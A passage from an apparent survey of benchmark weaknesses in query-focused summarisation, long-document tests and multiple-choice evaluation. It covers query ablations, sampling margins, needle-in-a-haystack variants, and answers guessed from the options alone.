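A simple model shows why length matters. Suppose that a document makes *n* equally prominent points, the summary has room for one, and the query determines which. A system that ignores the query chooses the right point with probability 1/*n*, which is 10% for ten points, 50% for two, and 100% for one. When Nema and colleagues introduced the task, their example was a document about the Super Bowl with a query about the half-time show, so a good summary would leave out the game. A paragraph written to support a single headline usually has no second topic to leave out.

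Document length alone does not determine how much the query matters, though. The query mattered a great deal on MS MARCO, where the passages are also short (the York team cut them off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words). Even a short passage can hold several facts, and a search question is typically about one of them. The DUC clusters were long but did little to test selection. Longer Debatepedia documents would make the query more useful only if the extra text contained a different point.

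### How much a sample can prove

The 52% comes from 100 items out of more than 13,000, and another random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. For a share p̂ in a sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

With p̂ = 0.52 and n = 100, the margin of error is 0.098, so the interval runs from about 42% to 62%. The sample therefore does not establish that a majority of the queries are unrelated, although Laskar and colleagues write that "most queries" are. Shares of a subgroup are even less certain. If 39 of the 48 relevant queries had generic summaries, the share would be 81%, with an interval from 70% to 92%.

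An auditor can use the same formula to decide in advance how many items to read. The margin is widest when the share is 50%, so the safe number is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / margin²

For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 385 items. A margin of 10 points takes only 97, because halving the margin requires four times as many items. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 385 items would be about right for a benchmark of 13,000 items or 13 million.

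The formula breaks down if the auditor finds no faults at all, because it then gives a margin of zero. The better question is how high the true fault rate *d* could be if a sample of 100 still had a 5% chance of containing no faults:

(1 − d)^100 = 0.05, so d ≈ 0.03

The upper bound is therefore about 3%, and for other sample sizes it is roughly 3/*n*. A dataset the size of Debatepedia could contain about 400 faulty items even if a sample of 100 had none.

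All of these figures assume that the auditors judged every item correctly. Suppose that a reader wrongly rejects one in five relevant queries and never makes the opposite mistake. If 40% of the queries were truly unrelated, this reader would report

0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.52

or 52%. The true figure would then be outside the 95% interval, and reading more items would not help, because the reader would go on making the same mistake.

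This is why an audit needs at least two people who label the items independently, and a measure of how well they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. If two readers each flag five items out of 100 and never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of the items but on none of the faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

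Two readers who each flag 5% of items at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa in this example is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If both readers instead flag 52% of the items and agree on 80 out of 100, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60.

Laskar and colleagues did not report how many readers they used or how well those readers agreed. The MBA example suggests that a second reader might have disagreed quite often. In *Reinforcement Replaces Supervision*, Nath, Bhattacharyya and Khadilkar (2023) had two people judge whether summaries were correct, and reported kappas of 0.61 or more. High agreement does not prove that the readers are right, because they may share a misunderstanding, but low agreement suggests that the category is vague.

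### Rewriting the queries with language models

Two years after the audit, the three researchers who conducted it and two colleagues tried to repair the benchmark. In *Can Large Language Models Fix Data Annotation Errors?* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), they gave all 13,719 items to two language models, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's PaLM-2, and asked whether each query was relevant to the summary. ChatGPT flagged 6,435 queries (47%) as irrelevant, while PaLM-2 flagged 659 (5%).

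Three people then checked a sample of 100 instances. By majority vote, the precision was 63% for ChatGPT and 75% for PaLM-2. If precision has its usual meaning here, the share of flagged queries that were irrelevant, ChatGPT correctly flagged about 4,050 queries and PaLM-2 about 490. On that reading, PaLM-2's flags were slightly more reliable, but it missed the great majority of the irrelevant queries. With samples of this size, the 12-point difference in precision could be chance. The tenfold difference in the number of flags is too large to be chance and suggests that the models applied very different standards of relevance.

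Next, the team gave each model the document and reference summary of every item it had flagged and asked for a more suitable query. One item paired a query about whether an MBA helps entrepreneurs with a document about product managers. Both models replaced the query with "Is an MBA necessary for product managers?"

The team also made a filtered version of the dataset. They dropped every document shorter than 75 words, which they had judged from reading items to be roughly the length at which a query could start to matter. They also dropped summaries shorter than five words, such as one that consisted only of "News." This left 6,005 of the 13,719 items. *CQSumDP* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes a slightly smaller filtered set whose training documents average 107 words.

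To compare the versions, the team fine-tuned three models on each and tested them all on MS MARCO. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Training data | BART | Pegasus | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Debatepedia | 37.8 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| ChatGPT's queries, all items kept | 38.4 | 43.7 | 44.7 |
| PaLM-2's queries, all items kept | 39.1 | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| Original queries, short items dropped | – | – | 45.7 |
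| ChatGPT's queries, short items dropped | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| PaLM-2's queries, short items dropped | 41.4 | 44.7 | 47.3 |

Rewriting the queries without filtering slightly lowered T5's score, and filtering without rewriting raised it by only 0.6 points. Doing both raised it by 2.5 points, from 45.1 to 47.6. The team concluded that rewriting the queries alone may not be useful, though it raised Pegasus's score by 12.5 points.

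The results for PaLM-2 cast doubt on how much the new queries contributed. In the filtered training set, PaLM-2 flagged only 218 of 5,291 queries, while ChatGPT flagged 2,171. Yet T5 scored almost the same with either model's rewrites, and 1.6 to 1.9 points less with none. The 218 rewrites are unlikely to have added 1.6 points if some 2,000 more added only another 0.3. Scores probably vary by a point or two between training runs, which would make the T5 results too noisy to separate these effects. The large gain for Pegasus looks suspicious for the same reason, since its score rose by 8.9 points when PaLM-2 changed only 5% of the training queries. Pegasus's score of 31.2 on the original data may just have come from a bad run.

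The earlier version of the work offers a cleaner comparison because it rewrote all the queries in the filtered set but kept the same documents and summaries. With the new queries, MS MARCO scores rose by 0.9 points for BART, 3.4 for Pegasus and 1.1 for T5, so the rewriting probably makes the set slightly better as training material.

Scores on MS MARCO cannot show whether the repaired Debatepedia is a better test. A rewritten query is relevant to its summary, but a system may still be able to write that summary without the query. If the query about merit pay became "Does merit pay lead teachers to cheat?", it would fit the reference summary perfectly, but a system that never saw the query would still write about cheating.

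The language model has read the reference, so its query may give away part of the answer. ChatGPT's queries share 15.2% of their words with the references, compared with 10.6% for the original queries. When Laskar and colleagues trained and tested BART on the filtered items, its ROUGE-1 score was 42.3 with the new queries and 40.0 with the old ones. The higher score could mean that the new queries help a system focus, or that they supply some of the reference's wording.

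The later paper by Laskar and colleagues trains T5 on the filtered items and tests it on MS MARCO. Removing the queries from training lowers the score from 47.6 to 42.2. This shows that training with queries prepares a model for a task that requires them, but not that the repaired Debatepedia is such a task. The obvious way to check that is to repeat the query ablation on the repaired test items, which this experiment does not do.

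### Wrong queries and wrong documents

A query ablation with retraining measures what a dataset demands, but a model may still use a query that it could do without, as RoBERTa did with the premises in SNLI. To check this, researchers can leave the model alone and change its input:

| Change to the input | If the summary or its score hardly changes | If it changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the query empty | The model does not need the query for this item | The model needs the query, or the unfamiliar input confuses it |
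| Use a query from another item | The model ignores the query | The model responds to the query |
| Use a document from another item | The model is writing from the query and its own memory | The model relies on the document |

A wrong query is often more informative than an empty one, because the input still looks normal. The wrong query should also be plausible. For the paragraph about algae and land, a good choice is another question from the same debate, "Does algae biofuel use too much water?" A system that follows its query should output something about water or state that the paragraph doesn't mention it. If it still writes that photo-bioreactors need very little land, it has ignored the query. A query about marijuana would be easier to reject and would reveal less.

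The document swap tests for the opposite failure. Nath and colleagues trained versions of BART on ELI5, a large set of open-ended questions with web documents and long answers. One version learned in the ordinary way, by predicting the reference word by word. Others learned by reinforcement, with a reward for the similarity of the whole summary to the reference. The team then tested them on 250 new items, with documents from Wikipedia and school textbooks that average 931 words, and tested them again with a random document in place of the right one:

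| Version of BART | Right document, ROUGE-L | Random document, ROUGE-L | Average summary length (right document) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.40 | 20.96 | 96 words |
| Best reinforcement-trained version | 41.29 | 23.50 | 233 words |

The ordinary version kept 79% of its score when given a document unrelated to the query. Nath and colleagues concluded that it tends to ignore the document. Its output supported this, because the text was relevant to the query but its content was not in the document. The reinforcement-trained version lost much more of its score, which they took as evidence that it had learned to summarise.

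The scores alone are less conclusive. All eight systems scored between 20.9 and 23.6 with random documents, which may be close to what any fluent text on the right topic would score. The ordinary version kept a larger share of its score partly because its score with the real documents was lower. A run with both a random document and a random query would have shown how much of the 20.96 came from the query. The difference in length also complicates the comparison, because ROUGE is sensitive to length.

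The training data may explain why a model would learn to ignore the document. Nath and colleagues found ELI5 items in which the document was irrelevant to the question, and noticed that their models often copied the query into the summary in such cases. A model trained on many such items learns to do without the document, much as a model trained on Debatepedia learns to do without the query.

In their own test set, some documents have more than one query, with an average of 1.41 per document. This allows a check on whether a model's summary changes with the query, but a change doesn't show that the summary is accurate or relevant. In one of their examples, the ordinary version of BART wrote different summaries for two queries about the same document, and both were mostly invented or irrelevant.

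### Query ablations on newer datasets

Later benchmarks have much longer documents. *QMSum* (2021) introduced a benchmark that asks for summaries of particular parts of a meeting. Its transcripts average about 9,000 tokens and its summaries 70, according to *Learning to Rank Salient Content for Query-focused Summarization* (2024). The same paper reports that in SQuALITY, a set of questions about stories, the stories average 5,200 tokens and the summaries 237.

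Both benchmarks also include several questions about each text. QMSum has 1,808 queries for 232 meetings, and SQuALITY has 500 questions for 100 stories. As with SQuAD, a system that ignores the query will do badly, provided that the reference answers differ from question to question. Using several questions per text is a better safeguard than length, but it does not replace an ablation.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study on Long Dialogue Summarization*, tested two systems on QMSum with and without the query. They gave the systems only the passages that people had marked as relevant to the query, so that the results would not depend on how well a system searched the transcript. BART scored 39.88 on ROUGE-1 with the query and 34.48 without it. HMNet, a network designed for long meetings, scored 36.8 and 35.1. For BART, the loss is almost five times as large as on Debatepedia,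 even though people had already used the query to choose the text. Some of the loss may come from names and phrases that the reference summaries repeat from the query.

In the same study, BART scored 31.1 when it summarised randomly chosen parts of the transcript, 32.9 with parts chosen by a standard search method, and 29.9 with parts chosen by a neural network trained for the purpose. It scored 36.6 with the passages people had marked, so selection does matter in QMSum, and the problem was mainly that the automatic methods selected badly. Vig, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Neural Models for Query-Focused Summarization*, also found that taking the start of a meeting was competitive with trained selection methods when each filled BART's input limit, and that all of them were far behind human selection.

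Some experiments resemble a query ablation but test something else. In *Data Augmentation for Abstractive Query-Focused Multi-Document Summarization*, Pasunuru, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) took a model that already had the query in its input and added a separate component to process the query. On a dataset of real search queries, ROUGE-1 rose from 43.60 to 44.11. On WikiSum, where the "query" is the title of a Wikipedia article and the reference is its opening paragraph, the score fell from 38.03 to 35.70. The researchers reasonably blamed the design of WikiSum, since an article's title does not single out any part of the article. But because the baseline also had the query, these results do not show how well a system would do without it.

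The same distinction applies to *Query-Focused Event Summarization* (2026), which introduces a large new dataset and tests its system without retrieval, using all the documents. Quality drops markedly, but less than the researchers expected because a later step also filters out irrelevant material. The result is evidence that filtering helps, but the experiment doesn't ablate the query, which would require removing the query from every step.

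*Cross-Document Event-Keyed Summarization* (2024) comes closer to a full test. Its systems summarise what several texts report about one event, using a structured description of the event in place of a query. The researchers removed the description, then the texts, then only the details of who and what was involved. Systems did best with everything included, which supports the claim that the task is more than ordinary summarisation.

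Researchers kept using Debatepedia after the audit. *Label-Free Topic-Focused Summarization Using Query Augmentation* (2024) compares its method with several older models, three of them trained on Debatepedia. One of the three scored 16.2 on ROUGE-1, slightly more than the same model trained on QMSum (15.9), but BART scored 2.7 when trained on Debatepedia and 10.9 when trained on QMSum. A model trained on data in which the query seldom matters may be poor at following a topic. If so, a new method will look better against it than against a stronger baseline.

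## 2022 to 2026: long-document tests that can be passed without the long document

Debatepedia's documents were so short that a query rarely had anything to select. Longer documents look like the obvious remedy, and developers soon wanted tests that used them because language models could process more text at once. The most text a model can process at once is its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) reports that early language models could take in a few hundred tokens, while those of 2024 could take in 128,000 or even a million. Some could process a text as long as the New Testament at once.

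Benchmarks lagged behind the context lengths that developers advertised. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted in *∞BENCH* that public tests typically used about 10,000 tokens, and offered one that averaged over 100,000. Length is attractive to test creators because it is easy to count, matches the figure that developers advertise, and can be increased for new models by adding filler. But filler does not change what a question requires, so a question about one sentence on page three is still about that sentence when 300 more pages follow it.

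### Length, scope and dispersion

Goldman and colleagues argue that researchers should separate the length of an input from two other quantities. Scope is how much of the input the answer requires. Dispersion is how hard the required information is to find, which depends on how obscurely the text expresses it, how much irrelevant text surrounds it, and how often the text repeats it. (Wolhandler and colleagues used "dispersion" for something else, the number of documents a summary draws on.) Their example is a set of questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City:

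| Question | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| What is the city's estimated population? | Small | Low |
| How many syllables are in the document? | The whole text | Low |
| Was the mayor elected before or after Hurricane Sandy? | Small, but from at least two places | Higher |
| What makes the city prominent on the world stage? | Large | High |

The article is equally long in all four rows. Goldman and colleagues surveyed existing tests and found that most had a small scope, and that those with the largest scope were artificial tasks with low dispersion, such as finding the most common words. They rated scope and dispersion by judgement, without a formula.

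Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned both ideas into numbers:

scope = required tokens / all tokens

dispersion = unneeded tokens between the first and last required passages / all unneeded tokens

Suppose a question about a 100,000-token document requires two passages of 300 tokens each, and the second passage ends 40,000 tokens after the first begins. Scope is then 600/100,000, or 0.6%, and dispersion is 39,400/99,400, or 0.40.

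That is close to a typical item in LURCH, the benchmark that Qin and colleagues assembled from 17 existing sources. Its 6,550 items have a median length of 103,000 tokens and a median scope of 0.66%, which at that length is about 680 tokens, or roughly a page. The true requirement may be even smaller, because for many items the team expanded each piece of evidence to its whole paragraph or table. The median scope is this small even though the team favored questions that combine evidence over those that look up single facts. Among items with more than one required passage, the median dispersion is 0.39.

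The formula for dispersion captures only part of what Goldman and colleagues meant, because it gives zero to any question that requires only one passage, even if the wording makes that passage hard to find.

### Needles that share words with the question

The best-known long-input test, needle-in-a-haystack, has the smallest scope. Researchers insert a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask about that sentence. *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (2024) gives the classic example, in which the needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, the haystack is a collection of essays, and the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nine of the question's ten words also appear in the needle, so a search for matching words would find the answer without any understanding of the essays. The systems that Jia and Liang fooled on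 SQuAD seem to have relied on the same kind of matching.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. In one item, the needle is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share almost no words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-input score. GPT-4o's high score on short inputs rules out ignorance of geography as the reason for its failures on longer ones. When the team worded the questions more like the needles, models found the answers much more easily.

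Results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, show how much the choice of test matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports its accuracy on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER, a 2024 collection of needle tests and other long-input tasks:

| Input length | RULER question answering | NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 86.4% | 36.7% |
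| 32,000 tokens | 77.0% | 17.2% |

At 32,000 tokens, the model looks like a competent reader on one test and a very poor one on the other. But it already did badly on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, possibly because it is bad at connecting opera houses with cities. Much of the difference between the columns therefore has nothing to do with length.

### Books that models already know

Novels are a natural source of long inputs, but models have often been trained on the famous ones, along with reviews and plot summaries of them. ∞Bench changed the main characters' names to try to prevent recall. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, and it recognised the originals and identified the changed names.

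The direct way to check whether a test requires its document is to ask the questions without it, as in question-only tests of reading comprehension. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, discarded any question that a model could answer well enough without the text. They had good reason to, since some of their multi-document questions came from HotpotQA, much of which current models can answer from memory. A model that remembers an answer can still give it when the question is padded with 100,000 tokens of other articles. Qin and colleagues applied a similar filter to LURCH.

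Like MuSiQue's filters, this filter goes out of date as models learn more. A model that cannot answer from memory alone may still need only a page of the book to recall the rest.

Karpinska and colleagues avoided famous books almost entirely when they built NoCha, which has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read a novel wrote a true claim and a false one about the same point. One true claim on NoCha's website is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, despite her professional skills. A model reads the whole book, judges each claim separately, and gets credit only if it is right about both claims in a pair. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and calling every claim true scores zero.

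The novels were new to the models of 2024, but later models may have been trained on text about them. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the creators keep adding books, which they have promised to do.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses another defence. It adapts NoLiMa so that a model must cite the needle as well as answer. In one version, it also adds a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory will give the wrong answer.

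### How much of the text is enough

Researchers can test how much of a document a question requires by giving the model only part of it and measuring how the score changes. A truncation curve plots the score against the share of the text the model reads, starting from the beginning. A retrieval curve plots it against the number of passages a search program supplies. If either curve levels off early, the rest of the document adds little to the score. Kaushik and Lipton used an early version of this method when they gave models only the last sentence of each story.

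Karpinska and colleagues produced a retrieval curve for NoCha. They used BM25, a standard keyword search method, to pick the excerpts that best matched each claim, and gave GPT-4o those excerpts in place of the book. Excerpts averaged 285 words. The scores below are for about 350 pairs that all the leading models had attempted:

| What GPT-4o read | Approximate words | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
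| 5 excerpts | 1,400 | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 7,100 | 46.5% |
| 50 excerpts | 14,300 | 51.0% |
| The whole book | Varies by book | 58.2% |

Five excerpts were almost useless, which would not happen on a needle test where the question and the needle share words. Fifty excerpts gave GPT-4o nearly four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that it got from the whole book. But this is weak evidence that 50 excerpts contain nearly everything a reader needs, because GPT-4o got more than 40% of the pairs wrong even with the whole book. People who had read the same books agreed with 97.4% of the labels on individual claims. The memory network's results on the Children's Book Test were hard to interpret for the same reason.

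In a manual audit of 121 pairs, readers judged that one or two sentences were enough to settle 12.4% of them, a single longer passage was enough for 39.7%, and the remaining 47.9% required reasoning about the whole book. With a sample of this size, that last figure could be anywhere from 39% to 57%. Even so, about half of the pairs in a benchmark designed to test whole-book reading can be settled from one place in the book. The models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that needed only a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book.

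When a retrieval curve shows a high score with a few passages, those passages were enough to answer the question. A low score is harder to interpret, because the question may require more text or the search may have picked the wrong passages.

### Separating length from base ability

Even if every question requires the whole document, a ranking by average score can mislead. A model that is good at answering questions in general may rank first on a long-document test despite getting much worse as documents grow. Yang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call LongScore. They first estimate a model's base ability from inputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens:

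base = (S₂ₖ + S₄ₖ + S₆ₖ) / 3

They then express the score at a longer length *l* as a proportional change from that base:

LongScore = (S_l − base) / base

To test at every length, they mix the article that contains the answer with other articles until the input is as long as they want. The average column here covers lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Base | Average on long inputs | LongScore |
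|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B has the highest average and the worst LongScore. It lost 18.4 of its 59.1 points, or 31.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B lost only 17.4%. This is plausible because the Qwen models were built for 32,000 tokens and the team had extended them to 128,000. LongScore is better for comparing methods of extending a context window, but the average is still better for finding the model that gives the best answers about long documents, which here is Qwen.

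The formula also understates the decline of weak models when guessing earns points. If one model falls from 30% to 25% on long inputs in a four-option test, and another falls from 90% to 70%, their LongScores are −17% and −22%. The first model looks sturdier, even though it now does no better than guessing. A fairer comparison subtracts the 25% expected from guessing from every score before applying the formula, which gives −100% and −31%.

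### The Dresden item, test by test

NoLiMa's question about Dresden is an example of an item that does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Here we assume that the book is 32,000 tokens long and the sentence about Yuki takes up 12 of them.

| Test | Result for this item |
|---|---|
| Scope | 12/32,000, or about 0.04% |
| Dispersion, by the formula of Qin and colleagues | Zero, because there is one required passage |
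| Word overlap | Almost none, so matching words won't find the needle |
| No document | The model can only guess a name |
| First half of the book only | About half of the versions become unanswerable, if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere |
| Retrieval | A keyword search for "Dresden" misses the needle, but one correct passage is enough |
| LongScore, using GPT-4o's averages on NoLiMa | (69.7 − 99.3) / 99.3, or −30% |

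The item is a fair test of whether a model can find something by its meaning in a large text, but not of whether it can combine information from across a book, because a reader who opened the book at the right page could ignore the rest. Scores on such items are therefore poor evidence that a model understands novels.

To make a needle-in-a-haystack test depend on more of the book, its creators could scatter 40 sentences about where characters live through the text and ask how many live in Germany. A model that handles each sentence correctly 98% of the time would get all 40 right only 0.98^40, or 45%, of the time. The question can therefore reveal small lapses that a single needle would seldom reveal. But it is still fairly easy to divide up, since a system can count the matching characters in each chapter and add the results.

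### Readers in a hurry and other designs

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tested whether questions required careful reading by limiting the time people had to answer them. They hired writers to read whole stories and articles, averaging 5,159 tokens, and write multiple-choice questions about them. Five other people then had 40 seconds per question to skim or search the text, plus five seconds to answer. If most of them got it wrong but people with unlimited time got it right, the question went into a subset called HARD, which contains half of the 6,737 questions.

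| | All questions | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| Best system, reading 300 selected words | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| Same model, with no text | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The time limit selected HARD questions that were harder for both people and models, but it was less successful at selecting questions that require much of the text. Raters judged that at least a third of the text was necessary for 26.1% of HARD questions and 21.7% of the others, and they agreed so little (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) that even this small difference is doubtful. A hurried person can get a question wrong because the relevant paragraph is hard to find. A model reads every paragraph, so the same question may be easy for it.

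In the no-text row, the model saw only the options and scored 43.3%. Its gain over guessing was 60% of the best system's gain with the text. Pang and colleagues suggested that models were using the text badly, which is likely, but the no-text score also means many questions contain clues to their answers.

In a further experiment, they used the correct answer to choose the 300 words, and the best score rose to 78.3%. They took the remaining gap of 15 points as proof that the questions require reasoning over the full text. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that most of the questions don't, since a rather weak model answered more than three-quarters of them from a few paragraphs. Neither conclusion is secure, because choosing text that resembles the correct answer helps a model pick that answer.

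Later collections were designed for much longer inputs:

- *LongBench* (2023) covers 21 tasks in six categories. Each item has a fixed length, and Yang and colleagues found that many were short. In its MultiNews task, the largest group of items had under 4,000 tokens.
- RULER lets researchers set the length and the position of the answer. It goes beyond single needles to tasks such as tracking variables, finding common words and answering questions from a set of documents.
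- *HELMET* (2024) also has adjustable lengths, with more varied tasks and a language model to score some of the answers. According to the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it does not filter out questions that models can answer from memory or correct for base ability.
- LongBench v2 uses questions that people wrote about documents, long dialogues and collections of computer code. Qin and colleagues count it among the tests that require reasoning as well as retrieval.

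Scores on needle tests and RULER poorly predict scores on NoCha, which tests models on novels. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo got 100% on the standard needle test and 81.2% on RULER, but 40.2% on NoCha. Command R, an open model, got 98% on the needle test and did worse than guessing on NoCha.

Qin and colleagues screened their 17 sources by reading five items from each and rejecting a source if any item was faulty. This catches sources with many faulty items but often misses those with fewer. A source in which 10% of the items are faulty would pass 59% of the time (0.9^5).

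### Scores in 2026

Those NoCha scores are out of date. Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, now have context windows of up to a million tokens and can almost always find a plainly worded fact in a long text. *SCOUT* (2026) says near-perfect needle scores create the illusion that models have mastered long inputs. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER largely saturated for frontier models, meaning their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them.

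Harder retrieval tests still distinguish between models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol scored 91.5% and Luna 41.3% on MRCR, an OpenAI test with several needles. Luna, a cheaper model, nearly matches Sol on most other tests, so an average over many benchmarks would hide this weakness.

Models have more room to improve on tests that require aggregation. OOLONG joins thousands of small classification problems into one long document and asks for totals or comparisons, so the answers depend on most of the text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* reported in October 2026 that frontier models had not saturated OOLONG. The newest model it tested was GPT-5.4, and later models may have come closer.

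### When length itself lowers the score

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found evidence that filler can make a long item harder than a short one, even when the item's scope is small. They took short problems from tests such as GSM8K and MMLU and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information at the start and the question at the end. They also asked the models to recite the problem, to check that the models could still find it.

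Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Being able to recite a problem on request does not prove that the model attended to it properly while solving it, so the team made the filler progressively less distracting:

1. They replaced the essays with blank spaces. Scores on every task still fell by at least 7% for the two open models.
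2. They moved the information next to the question, after the spaces. The drops reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.
3. They blocked the models from attending to the filler at all, so that only the gap in position remained. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%.

The blocked version provides the strongest evidence that something other than distraction is involved, but it is also the least natural version, because such a gap would rarely appear in training data.

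Closed models held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K. The largest reported loss, Claude's 67.6 points on MMLU, would put its score at 14.6%, well below what guessing would achieve. A score that low looks more like the result of refusals or badly formatted answers than of poor reasoning. Claude's figures for two unrelated tasks are also identical at every length, which suggests a copying error. The finding is well supported for two small open models but uncertain for the larger ones.

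Newer results from Qin and colleagues point to a smaller effect that depends on how widely the evidence is spread. They tested four models from 2026 on LURCH and compared shorter documents with longer ones (the 25th and 75th percentiles of length within each task). The longer documents lowered the predicted score by 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.0 when it was widely spread. The paper calls the second drop sharp, which seems too strong for two points. But all of its documents have at least 32,000 tokens, and most of the damage that Du and colleagues found could already have happened by that length. The comparison is also between different questions, which may differ in other ways.

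If longer inputs do lower scores, a benchmark for long documents should include some, because people who use models on contracts or novels will see the same drop in accuracy. A question that depends on only a small part of the document can measure that drop, provided that researchers also report the score on the same question without the filler.

Du and colleagues reduced the loss by having the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem using only that copy. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Many current systems do something similar by reading a long document in pieces. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes a long-input task, which comes with a lot of text, from a long context, in which the model holds all that text at once. The system in *Trained Agentic Context Management* splits a document among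 agents that each see at most 8,000 tokens. Its score on a million-token document would be evidence of how well it divides the work, not of how well a million-token context window works. On RULER's common-words task, the system's accuracy fell as documents grew because its agents discarded information needed for the final count.

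## 2023 to 2026: answers guessed from the options, and wrong answer keys

Brown and colleagues expected prompting to avoid most annotation artefacts, because a model that has not trained on a benchmark's items has had little chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote them. Multiple-choice tests are a good way to check this because each item shows the correct answer alongside several wrong ones. From 2024, researchers found that prompted models often picked the right option without seeing the question. Other teams checked the answer keys of well-known tests and found many errors, which matter more as systems approach a perfect score.

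### Options without a question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models, from the small Phi-2 to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The models saw only the four answer options and had to give the letter of the correct one. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, they scored significantly higher than a system that always gives the most common letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

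The prompts also contained 5 to 25 solved examples, again without questions. Twenty-five examples might teach a model a simple cue, so this was not quite a test of untrained models. Still, the examples gave far less help than the thousands of items used in fine-tuning.

The team tested three explanations. The first was memorisation, since the test items might have been in the models' training text. The researchers gave each model the question with uninformative options: the correct answer printed four times, four blanks, or no options at all. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and just one result beat the baseline, by very little. But a model that had memorised an answer's wording and not its letter would fail this check and still recognise the right option in a list, so memorisation could explain some of the scores.

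Balepur and colleagues next tested whether models were judging each option by itself or comparing the options, which could reveal a pattern such as one even number among three odd ones. They showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted *k* options, including the right one, scored 1/*k*. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they were given all four options together, so they must have been comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested this way did better with single options. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so each ending may carry signs of whether a person or a model wrote it.

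The third explanation was that a model works out the missing question and then answers it. The researchers had each model do this in two explicit steps, and its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to its options-only score. They then read 50 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 18 of those 43, the invented question meant the same as the original. In the 50 cases they read with wrong answers, the invented question never meant the same as the original. Guessing the question therefore explains some of the successes, but probably fewer than half.

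### How much the options reveal

A prompted model may miss clues that a trained model would find. To count them, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone and tested it on unseen items. The last column of the table estimates the share of items with a clue as (score − guessing) / (1 − guessing), assuming that the clue always works and that the system guesses on the remaining items.

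| Benchmark | Guessing | Score from options alone | Implied share of items with a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The fine-tuned model scored higher on GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, than on the original. The cleaning had removed the clues used by prompted models but left many others.

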